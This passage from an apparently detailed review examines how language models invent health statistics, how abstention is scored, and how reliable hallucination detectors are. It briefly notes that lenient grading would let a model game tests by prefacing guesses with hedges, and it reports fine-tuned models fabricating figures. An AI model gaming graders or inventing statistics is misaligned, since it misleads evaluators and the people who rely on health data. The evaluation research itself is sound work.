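Every question in AA-Omniscience has a published answer. On the answerable half of the example, B scores 62 and A scores 35. If the unanswerable half is included and every invented figure counts as wrong, both scores fall below zero and A scores higher than B. A high score on a test like AA-Omniscience is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when no figure exists.

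The index's scoring also reflects a judgement about how harmful wrong answers are. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, so by Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold for guessing to a one-in-three chance of being right. Both thresholds seem low for a death rate used in a vaccination plan.

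Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct. (Partial answers also count in the denominator, but the example has none.) This rate is easy to mistake for the share of all replies that were wrong. GPT-5's rate was 81%, but that applies only to the 61% of questions it failed to get right, so about half of all its replies were wrong. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If A learned the answers to 10 of the 15 answerable questions on which it had abstained, it would have 70 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 62.5% to 83% even though it made no new errors.

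*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for a different approach, comparing models when they answer equally often. Any single score must assign abstention a value relative to right and wrong answers, and accuracy among answered questions avoids that choice only by ignoring the questions a model skipped. If B attached a confidence to each of its 183 figures, a researcher could keep the 125 in which it was most confident and compare them with A's 125. In the best case, all 80 of B's correct figures would be kept, and 36% of the 125 would be wrong or invented, compared with 52% for A. If B's confidence were unrelated to correctness, its share would stay near 56%.

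Repeating this for every possible cut-off traces a curve of the error share *r* against the share of questions answered, *c*. The area under it,

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc,$$

summarises how well a model's confidence separates its good figures from its bad ones, and lower is better. This does require a usable confidence score for each answer. In Abstain-QA, asking models to rate their own confidence did not consistently beat simply asking the question.

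### How much a hundred questions can show

A's fabrication rate of 40% comes from 100 questions, and another 100 of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* out of *n* questions, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 out of 100, the interval runs from about 31% to 50%, and for B's 85 it runs from 77% to 91%. They are far apart, so the difference in fabrication rates is very unlikely to be luck. The shares of given figures that are wrong or invented have intervals of 43% to 61% for A and 49% to 63% for B, so this test cannot tell the models apart on that measure.

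Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions. A model that invented no figures in 100 tries could still have a true rate of nearly 4%. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about one country's missing survey are closer to one question asked a hundred times, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Estimates that are labelled as estimates

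Besides stating a figure as fact or giving no figure, a model can give a labelled estimate, which is a number presented as the model's own approximation, with its basis or uncertainty stated. For example, a model might reply that there was no survey in 2024 but that, judging by neighbouring countries, the prevalence is probably around 30% and could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Researchers disagree about the value of such estimates.

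Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, argues that a model's approximation is useful when it is too late to ask the people who knew. In early 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency laid off staff across the federal government, and researchers wanted to know whether it had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation. Officials surveyed after the layoffs would already have known which agencies had lost staff, so Wu asked three open models, all released before the layoffs, which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal. Each model compared all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies three times, and Wu converted the results into a score for each agency. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of federal executives. That is impressive, although the survey's results had been public for years and the models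 may have learned from them.

Wu sets two conditions for using a model in this way. There must be good reason to think that the quantity matters for the outcome under study, and the survey must be one that researchers cannot run now but could have run before. If nobody could reach the population earlier either, Wu warns, the model probably lacks the training data to give reliable estimates. The paused CDC databases would meet the second condition fairly well, but a province where nobody has ever tested women for anaemia would not.

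Wu also concedes that training data may be biased, that a model's uncertainty is hard to quantify, and that there is often nothing to check a new measure against.

In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write survey records for imaginary adults in Colorado and Mississippi (6,220 for one state and 3,044 for the other). The records contained answers to 14 questions from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large US health survey. The models received no example records or target percentages. The researchers then compared the answers with the real 2023 survey, using a divergence measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and approaches 1 as they become more different.

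Both models correctly made Colorado healthier than Mississippi. The split between men and women was almost exactly right, and exercise was close, with an average divergence of 0.009. Health insurance was the least accurate, at 0.129. Both models greatly underestimated the share of people without insurance, and GPT-4.1 produced no uninsured people, so an estimate based on its records would put the uninsured rate at 0%.

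Anderson and colleagues also combined the generated records with census data to estimate health in small areas. For fair or poor general health in Mississippi, the estimates correlated with an official benchmark at 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.87 for Gemini, slightly better than the 0.83 from real survey records. For insurance there, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.26, compared with 0.48 for the real records. They conclude that generated data shows promise as a supplement but cannot yet replace a survey. The test was fairly easy, since the survey is prominent and the models have probably learned something about its results.

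The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Wu's method produces relative scores that rank agencies from liberal to conservative. The models in Anderson and colleagues' study were also fairly good at ranking, such as identifying which state or neighbourhood has worse health, but were less reliable on the actual percentages. In Colorado, both models' estimates tracked which areas had poorer health but tended to understate how many people were in poor health. Health statistics are percentages or rates, so success at ranking carries over to them only partly.

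Whether a labelled estimate counts as an invention depends on the researcher's judgement, and the choice can change which model scores better. Suppose that 10 of A's 40 figures for unanswerable questions and 65 of B's 85 were labelled as estimates. A strict scorer, who thinks any number will end up in a report without its label, counts them all as inventions, so the fabrication rates stay at 40% for A and 85% for B. A lenient scorer, who considers an honest approximation a good answer, doesn't count them as inventions, so the rates fall to 30% for A and 20% for B, making B the better model.

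*Know Your Limits* suggests weighting partial abstentions. If a labelled estimate counts as half an invention, the invention rates are 35% for A and 52.5% for B. B has the lower rate only when the weight is below about 0.18, so a paper that used a weight would need to justify it.

Some existing tests are lenient towards hedged answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or caveats, or answers only part of the question. In the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a reply that denies knowing who proposed an idea and then offers two possible names counts as not attempted. Under rules like these, a model could avoid the penalty for wrong answers by putting "I'm not certain, but" in front of every guess. Reporting labelled estimates as a third category, and requiring a stated basis or range before a number qualifies, would make this harder.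 It would also let readers calculate scores under stricter or more lenient rules.

An estimate in its own category can also have its own score. Renda and colleagues asked models for a probability distribution instead of a single number and compared it with the value calculated from the data. One of their measures, the continuous ranked probability score, is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbb{1}[x \geq y]\right)^2 dx$$

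where *y* is the true value, *F*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to values up to *x*, and the bracketed term is 1 from the true value upwards and 0 below it. A narrow distribution in the wrong place scores badly, and so does one so wide that it commits to nothing.

Renda and colleagues used estimates from a random sample of five people as a baseline for the models' scores. On the 74 health statistics, OpenAI's o4-mini scored best of the models they tested, but its score was still 17% worse than the five-person sample's. Its central estimate was closer to the truth than the five-person estimate 74% of the time, but closer than a 30-person estimate only 38% of the time. Five people is a very small sample, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points for a prevalence near 30%.

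This kind of scoring needs a known true value, *y*, that the researcher has kept from the model, so it cannot be used for a prevalence that nobody has measured. A researcher can show that a model's ranges are trustworthy for hidden figures, but has to assume that they are equally trustworthy for missing ones, which are often for poorer and less studied places.

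## How are invented figures detected in free text, and how reliable are the detectors?

A test question that asks for one number usually gets one number back, which is easy to grade. Ordinary replies are paragraphs that can mix real figures with invented ones, so researchers check each claim separately rather than grading the reply as a whole.

Suppose a user asks about anaemia in the imaginary country and the model replies: "In 2023, 30.7% of women aged 15 to 49 worldwide had anaemia, including 22% of pregnant women. In this country's northern province, the 2024 national survey put the figure at 41.3%."

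A checker splits this into statements of one fact each and records the unit, population, year and source of every figure. The two sentences contain seven numbers, but four of them are years or ages. Some details have to come from elsewhere in the reply: the 22% takes its year and the word "worldwide" from the start of its sentence, and "the figure" can't be understood without the sentence before it. If the checker loses these details, it will look up the wrong thing. The checker then searches a reference, here WHO's tables and the country's survey reports, and labels each claim.

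| Figure | Population and year | Source given | Reference value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.7% with anaemia | Women aged 15 to 49 worldwide, 2023 | None | 30.7% | Supported |
| 22% with anaemia | Pregnant women worldwide, 2023 | None | 35.5% | Contradicted |
| 41.3% with anaemia | Women in the northern province, 2024 | 2024 national survey | None found | Unsupported |

Checkers label most invented figures "unsupported", but they give the same label to real figures that the search missed. In this case the checker can also tell that the stated source is false, because the country ran no survey in 2024. It makes sense to record the number and its source as two claims, the first unsupported and the second false.

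### The checker's own mistakes

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often such a judge is right. They told GPT-5.4 to answer 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines from memory and without hedging. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims. For each claim about a guideline, software fetched the five most similar guideline passages, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims.

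Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of fetching passages, three times each, and checked by hand all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini marked as refuted on its first pass. Many of the 606 were repeats.

| Result of the audit | Flagged claims | After merging repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claim contradicts the guideline (true hallucination) | 284 | 59 |
| Claim agrees with the guideline (verifier's error) | 235 | 75 |
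| Claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| Claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Only 47% of the flags were true hallucinations, or 37% after merging repeats. The 47% rises to 53% if claims from another version of a guideline count as errors, as an outdated prevalence would.

The most common type of error was a wrong numeric threshold, such as a shifted cut-off or dose, which accounted for 25 of the 59 confirmed errors. Only six errors cited a part of a guideline for something it did not contain. Most of the errors were near misses, which Masimov and colleagues attribute to imperfectly recalled values from older guidelines or similar patient groups. The study is therefore mainly a test of detecting wrong figures. It provides less evidence about detecting figures invented where no real one exists, because its questions came from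 the guidelines themselves.

This system would probably leave an invented prevalence unchanged. No passage would mention the figure, so the verifier should label it unverifiable, and the system rewrites only refuted claims. Rewriting only refuted claims is sensible when the reference covers only selected sections of a guideline. In the anaemia reply, the system would correct the 22% but not the 41.3%. A detector meant for invented health statistics has to flag unverifiable figures too, even though it will then also flag real ones that its reference lacks.

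Baghirli, a practising internist, also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's labels. Five were wrong, all by small margins. Two gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of 170, for example. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the estimated error rate is 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims. The sample included only claims labelled supported, so the estimate does not cover the unverifiable ones.

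### What this does to a reported rate

These results allow a rough calculation of how a model judge distorts a hallucination rate. If about 452 errors got through and the verifier caught 284, it caught about 39% of them (the wide interval allows anything from 23% to 75%). It also flagged 322 claims that were not true hallucinations, about 2.3% of all such claims. If *e* is the true share of wrong claims, *s* the share of wrong claims that the judge flags and *f* the share of other claims that it flags, then

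$$\text{reported rate} = e\,s + (1 - e)\,f$$

If a detector flags 39% of errors (*s* = 0.39) and 2.3% of correct claims (*f* = 0.023), a model that made no errors would have a reported error rate of 2.3%. A true rate of 5% would be reported as 4.1%, and a true rate of 10% as 6.0%. The reported rate can therefore be close to the true one, as at 5%, even when more than half of the flagged claims are correct. Comparisons between models are less accurate, since a model with a true rate of 10% makes twice as many errors as one at 5%, but its reported rate is less than one and a half times as high.

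A researcher can undo the distortion by having people check a sample of both flagged and accepted claims, estimating *s* and *f*, and solving for *e*:

$$e = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}$$

The cardiology values of *s* and *f* cannot be reused here, because both vary with the judge, the subject and the kind of error. A hallucination rate that rests on a model judge alone, without such a check, is hard to interpret. Even a large difference between two models could arise because the judge is more accurate on one model's style of answer.

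Adding a second judge can make flags more accurate, but many remain wrong and some real errors are missed. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages as GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.4 refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly refuted. Accepting a flag only when both models refuted the claim would have raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 61%, but missed 50 real hallucinations. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have failed to recognize some of its own errors.

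One run of the whole process flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the apparent misses may be errors that weren't in that run's answer.

False flags can introduce errors when software acts on them. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier wrongly refuted, 15 ended up wrong after GPT-5.4 tried to correct them.

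Human labels also have weaknesses. Baghirli was the only clinician involved and also co-wrote the paper. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists assess a model's answers about their own papers. A checklist of error types appeared to help the scientists notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. If scientists can miss invented claims about their own papers, a single reviewer checking hundreds of claims can probably miss some too.

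### Asking the same question again

Other detectors need no reference. They put the same question to a model several times and treat differing figures as a sign of invention, on the assumption that the model would repeat a figure it had learned. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced this approach for general replies from models whose inner workings are hidden. Kalai and colleagues tested about the simplest version on SimpleQA, in which a system abstains if two answers disagree.

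One way to detect invented figures is to ask a model the same question several times and score how far the later answers agree with the first. The model gives the first answer at a low temperature, which makes it choose its most likely tokens, and the others at a higher temperature, which allows more variation. *SelfCheckGPT* tried five ways of comparing the answers, including analysing word sequences, running a question-answering test and asking a language model.

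The choice matters for numbers because an average over all the words can hide most of the disagreement about a figure. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used the version based on word sequences, which averages how predictable each word of the first answer is, given the other answers. In "In 2024, 34.2% of women aged 15 to 49 had anaemia", ten of the eleven words could be identical in every sample while the prevalence changed each time. Extracting the figures and comparing only those would be better for health statistics.

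Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with a related problem, that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Their method groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread across the groups. In its simplest form, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the score is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

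Suppose ten answers about the northern province put anaemia at 41% four times, 38% three times, 29% twice and 52% once. The score is 1.28. Ten different figures would score 2.30, and ten identical ones would score zero. (Someone still has to decide whether 41% and 41.3% belong in the same group, which again calls for a tolerance.)

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical use, but Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only some hallucinations with it. They call these confabulations: answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that they change from one attempt to the next.

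A model can also give the same invented figure every time. If it has learned the country's 2014 result well, it may repeat that number for 2024 in all ten answers and attribute it to a 2024 survey. Because the answers agree, the score is zero and the detector doesn't flag the figure.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot with trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. They tested detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For errors that varied, semantic entropy rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

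That collapse was partly built into the test, since Tan and colleagues selected errors with no disagreement and then tested a measure of disagreement. Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is better evidence that these errors are harder to detect. A small network trained to spot errors from the model's internal states ranked 86% to 96% of pairs correctly for varying errors, but only 69% to 86% for self-consistent ones. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

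Checking an answer against a different model is more useful than sampling the same model again. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave a self-consistent wrong answer. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal states to the detector, it ranked 79% to 93% of pairs correctly for self-consistent errors. Health statistics may be a harder case, because two models trained on the 2014 survey could easily give the same outdated figure.

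Disagreement between answers can also be a false alarm. A model asked how many people died in the COVID-19 pandemic might alternate between WHO's totals for reported deaths and for excess deaths. The disagreement score would be high even though both figures are real.

### The same invented numbers in unrelated texts

A study of company reports gives an example of consistent invention, though it used no health data and tested small models trained for the experiment. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned one version of the open model Mistral-7B on about 1,000 financial writing tasks, and another on the same material plus about 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. Each version summarised 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

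Li and Liu sorted inventions by how hard they are to detect. They compared their software with two human annotators on a sample of summaries, keeping only the cases where the annotators agreed.

| Type of invention | Original model | After writing tasks | After writing, questions and calculations | Missed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency ("USD 1.3 billion") | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 1.1% |
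| Amount without a currency ("3.3 billion") | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Claim that implies a quantity ("revenue increased") | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 45.7% |

(The abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8%, but the detailed counts support the lower figure.) The original model's rates consist mostly of false alarms, in which the software flagged amounts or phrases that the model had copied correctly from the text.

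The 120 texts without amounts give the cleanest comparison, because any currency amount in their summaries must be invented. The original model included an amount in 1 of these summaries, the version trained on writing tasks in 116, and the version with calculations in 108. Fine-tuning on financial writing taught the model to supply amounts even when the text had none.

Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations makes invention worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. The whole increase came from 80 synthetic texts that contained amounts. On 80 excerpts from real company reports, the count fell from 72 after training on writing tasks alone to 62 when calculations were added.

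The same invented amounts often recurred. Half of the summaries from the version trained on calculations contained "USD 1011 million", whatever the text was about. Given a passage stating only that data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, both fine-tuned versions reported revenue of "USD 1.3 billion". Li and Liu ran the models at temperature zero and did not resample, but a number this dominant could well recur across repeated samples, so checking them for consistency might miss it. Comparing answers to different questions would expose it. For health statistics, a researcher could ask about fifty unrelated districts and count how often the same prevalence appears.

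The detector might also miss invented health statistics, which seldom have a currency sign. A prevalence is a percentage, and Li and Liu's scheme puts invented percentages in the same group as "revenue increased", where the software missed nearly half of the confirmed cases. Fine-tuning on health reports might also teach a model to fill in missing figures, but we can't tell from their experiment whether it would.

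### Does the cited page contain the figure?

When a reply cites a source, the checker knows where to look. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. If a reply gave 27.6% for anaemia in 2012 and linked to WHO's estimate for that year, the source would exist and support the claim, but it would be inadequate for someone planning next year's iron supplements.

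A citation can name a real source that lacks the cited fact, or link to the wrong source that happens to contain it. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, has categories for both cases. Two reviewers sorted every citation by whether the source was the one named and whether it contained the information.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system that a Stanford team built to check medical citations on a larger scale. The system generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare every statement with the sources. The team ran 1,200 questions through five models and collected more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

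Four of the models often gave web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with web search rarely did, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. For questions based on a Reddit forum where lay people ask doctors for advice, its sources fully supported only 30% of its answers. These models are long out of date, so the rates are of historical interest, but the procedure would work equally well on current models.

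In one numerical error, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but cited a page that covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use lower energies. To catch this, a checker has to compare both the device and the dose with the cited source. For a prevalence figure, it also has to check that the source describes the same population.

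Detectors can also count a failed lookup as an invented source. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models without search and looked up the citations in PubMed and CrossRef, two registries of publications. Some lookups failed for technical reasons. When those citations counted as hallucinations, 449 of the 500 responses (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination of any kind. Counting a citation only if the registries definitely lacked it lowered the number to 371 (74.2%). The other 78 responses were flagged only because lookups failed.

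Allaf and Ozcan found a similar gap for numbers. Their software flagged 53 responses for numerical claims with little or no verified support. Both authors, who are orthodontists, then rated the figures without knowing which model had produced them. They found wrong values in nine responses and acceptable but unsourced values in 36, and could not settle the other eight. Counting every flagged response as wrong would have overstated the number of wrong values almost sixfold.

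### When some errors count more than others

In the 89.8%, sound advice with a missing reference counts the same as a treatment protocol that does not exist. Allaf and Ozcan therefore separately counted the responses with errors that could change a treatment decision, such as an invented protocol, a superseded clinical claim or a number they had judged wrong. They found 65 such responses, or 13.0%.

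| Model | Any hallucination, failed lookups included | Any hallucination, failed lookups excluded | Could change treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points to 6, and no two models differ reliably on serious errors after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the 27-point gap reflects how often the models cite. Llama averaged 10.8 citations per response, nearly half of them absent from the registries, while Claude averaged 3.0, of which 16% were absent.

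Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places between the two measures, although Allaf and Ozcan write that the measures rank the models differently. Allaf and Ozcan also estimate that a study of this size had only a 56% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points, so the small gap does not show that the models are equally safe.

The 13.0% also depends on the questions asked. Forty-five of them mentioned something that does not exist, much like the "2024 National Haemoglobin Census", and 60 of the 65 serious responses were to these questions. This is partly because, under the coding rules, a response could count as inventing a protocol only if the question contained an invented element.

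The authors also chose the line between serious and minor errors after their main analysis. If invented appliances count as serious too, the share of responses with serious errors rises to 24.8% and the differences between models become statistically clear again. Adding every response flagged for unsourced numbers brings the share to 33.0%. The authors' line suits an orthodontist choosing a treatment, but someone allocating vaccines would need to treat unsourced numbers as serious, because relying on an untraceable coverage rate could lead to doses going to the wrong district.

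## How accurate are the health statistics that models recall from memory?

Most tests of models on health statistics cover published figures, so they measure how often a model gives a wrong figure, not how often it invents one when the data is missing. The results are still relevant to invented figures, because if a model often misstates the national prevalence of a disease, there is little reason to trust its figure for a province where nobody has measured it.

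No published test seems to have asked models released in 2026 for health statistics. The closest tests cover clinical policy and public-health claims. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy in July 2026. Every model improved with live web search, and accuracy reached 84% to 95%. The models improved even on questions written so that the easiest answer to find online is an outdated or foreign rule. The test's developers had expected search to make answers to these questions worse. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), four models, including a version of GPT-6, scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on a set of public-health claims and above 0.9 on most sets of medical exam questions.

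Models' high scores on rules and exams are weak evidence that they recall figures accurately, because many figures probably appear in far fewer documents. Researchers who asked for figures tested models from 2023 to 2025, so the error rates they found are mostly out of date, but the differences they found between kinds of figure may well persist.

### Correct, wrong and unanswered

Analysts who monitor drug safety compare how often an illness occurs among people taking a drug with how often it occurs among similar people who don't (the background rate). If the background rate is wrong, they can miss a side effect or see one that isn't there. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could supply these rates. The team, from the drug company Sanofi, wrote 21 questions on the prevalence and incidence of four conditions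 in the United States: hypertension, diabetes, laryngeal cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a fatal nerve disease). The questions covered years before 2021, because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. One researcher asked three chatbots each question twice, on different dates in late 2023. A figure within 10% of the published value counted as correct.

Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*. They put 22,000 numeric questions to early-2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each with several ranges to choose from and an "I do not know" option. The questions came from a database of medical relationships that the company Kahun had drawn from more than 50,000 published studies. Most of the database's questions concern sensitivity, which here includes how often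 people with a disorder have a particular symptom. Kahun funded the study and employs most of its authors, and the answer key comes from Kahun's own product.

Zhu and colleagues count unanswered questions against accuracy, while Avnat and colleagues leave them out. The five results are easier to read when each is expressed as a share of all replies.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
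|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | Zhu and colleagues | 76.2% | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| Bard | Zhu and colleagues | 50.0% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Zhu and colleagues | 45.2% | 16.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | Avnat and colleagues | 54.7% | 41.7% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avnat and colleagues | 39.0% | 24.6% | 36.3% |

ChatGPT-3.5 had the lowest accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' test but gave the fewest wrong figures, 7 in 42 replies compared with Bard's 15. When it answered, ChatGPT-3.5 was correct 73% of the time, compared with 58% for Bard and 78% for ChatGPT-4. Under the scoring used in the AA-Omniscience Index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, ChatGPT-3.5 would score 29 and Bard 14. Every question had a published answer, so all of the abstentions were over-abstentions.

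The samples are small. With 42 replies, ChatGPT-4's 76.2% has a 95% interval of about 61% to 87%. The real uncertainty is larger because each question appears twice. Bard could look things up on the internet, so its result does not measure memory alone.

In the larger test, Claude 3 Opus answered 63.7% of the numeric questions and got 61.3% of those right. GPT-4 answered 96.4% and got 56.7% of those right. (The paper's results table swaps GPT-4's accuracy and Claude's answer rate.) Under the same scoring as before, the two models score nearly the same, 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4.

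Those accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the models only had to pick a range. On a sample of 100 questions, random guessing would have scored 33%, and always picking the most common range would have scored 47%. Claude averaged 64.3% on this sample and GPT-4 averaged 55.8%, while two doctors and four medical students averaged 82.3%. Like the models, the doctors and students could reply "I do not know".

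Both models did better on 2,542 questions whose answers were words, such as the most common symptoms of a disease, answering about 68% to 69% correctly. Claude abstained on 5% of these, compared with 36% of the numeric questions.

### Did the models abstain on the right questions?

A model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong should answer most often in the fields where it is most accurate. Avnat and colleagues tested this by comparing answer rate with accuracy across groups of disorders, such as cancers and heart diseases. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4, and neither value was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that how often a model answers does not reliably predict how accurate its answers are.

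Their comparison was unlikely to show a link even if one existed. The reported P values are consistent with a sample of about 14 groups of disorders, and in a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant. GPT-4 declined to answer under 4% of numeric questions, so its answer rate had little room to vary. Its accuracy also varied little, from 53% for cancers to 60% for heart and circulatory disorders.

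Another, more basic reason may be that the type of question affects whether a model abstains. Claude abstained on seven times as many questions that asked for numbers as questions that asked for words. If a model abstains because a question asks for a number, its answer rate doesn't show which diseases it knows well. Avnat and colleagues suggest that abstention depends on the model, the context and the type of question.

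By the paper's question-level counts, GPT-4 and Claude both answered 13,867 of the numeric questions, and GPT-4 got 59.5% of these right. It got 51.5% right on the 7,348 questions that it answered and Claude skipped. So Claude tended to skip harder questions, at least if the questions that were hard for GPT-4 were also hard for Claude. But the tendency was weak, and Claude could probably have got about half of the skipped questions right.

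Most of Claude's lead came from skipping questions on which GPT-4 did badly. On the questions that both models answered, Claude was right 61.2% of the time, less than two percentage points ahead of GPT-4.

### Rare diseases, poor countries and small groups

Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts that appear only once in the training text implies that models should make more errors on obscure figures. The results for all three chatbots in Zhu and colleagues' study fit this prediction, but the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-3.5.

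| Chatbot | Accuracy on common diseases | Accuracy on rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Bard | 63.6% | 35.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 72.7% | 15.0% |

ChatGPT-3.5's 15% means 3 correct replies out of 20. It gave only seven wrong figures in the whole test, so it must have declined to answer in at least 10 of the other 17 replies. Much of its gap therefore comes from declining to answer about rare diseases, which is a better way to fail than giving a wrong rate.

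Countries differ as well. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. Maternal mortality is the only health statistic among them. The others include population, electricity access and carbon dioxide emissions. For an answer *a* and a published value *b*, they defined the error as

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is 0 for an exact match and approaches 1 as the two numbers move apart. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. Suppose a country has 500 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. An error of 0.461 would mean an answer of about 270 or 930, and even 0.316 would mean about 340 or 730.

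These averages cover all 11 statistics and include some small, weak models. The best model had an average error of 0.19, but the gap between regions appeared in all 20 models. The 15 countries with the highest errors were all low-income, and errors tended to be larger in countries with higher maternal mortality. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text about each country is a major cause, but they did not test this.

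Some of the errors were outdated figures. The questions didn't specify a year, and the researchers compared each answer with the average of the latest three years. When they compared the answers with individual years instead, 13 of the 20 models were closest to the 2021 values.

*WorldBench* cannot show whether models decline to answer more often when asked about poorer countries. The researchers told the models to give only the number, and discarded the replies from which their software could not extract one, about 11% of the total.

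They also asked for each figure five times, to see whether a model's answers varied more for the countries it got wrong. The correlation between variation and error was 0.75 for population but 0.16 for maternal mortality, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Looking for disagreement between repeated answers would therefore have been a poor way to detect errors in maternal mortality, the only health statistic in the test. In Zhu and colleagues' study, repeated answers often disagreed. Leaving out questions that a chatbot failed to answer both times, its two replies agreed to within 10% on 71.4% of questions for ChatGPT-4, 57.9% for Bard and 46.7% for ChatGPT-3.5.

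In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) tested four older models on COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh, a lower-income country. Together, the models wrote 100 questions from WHO reports and journal articles, and then each model answered all of them. Software compared the 400 replies with the source passages and labelled 32.8% as contradicting the passage, 5.8% as supported by it and the rest as neither.

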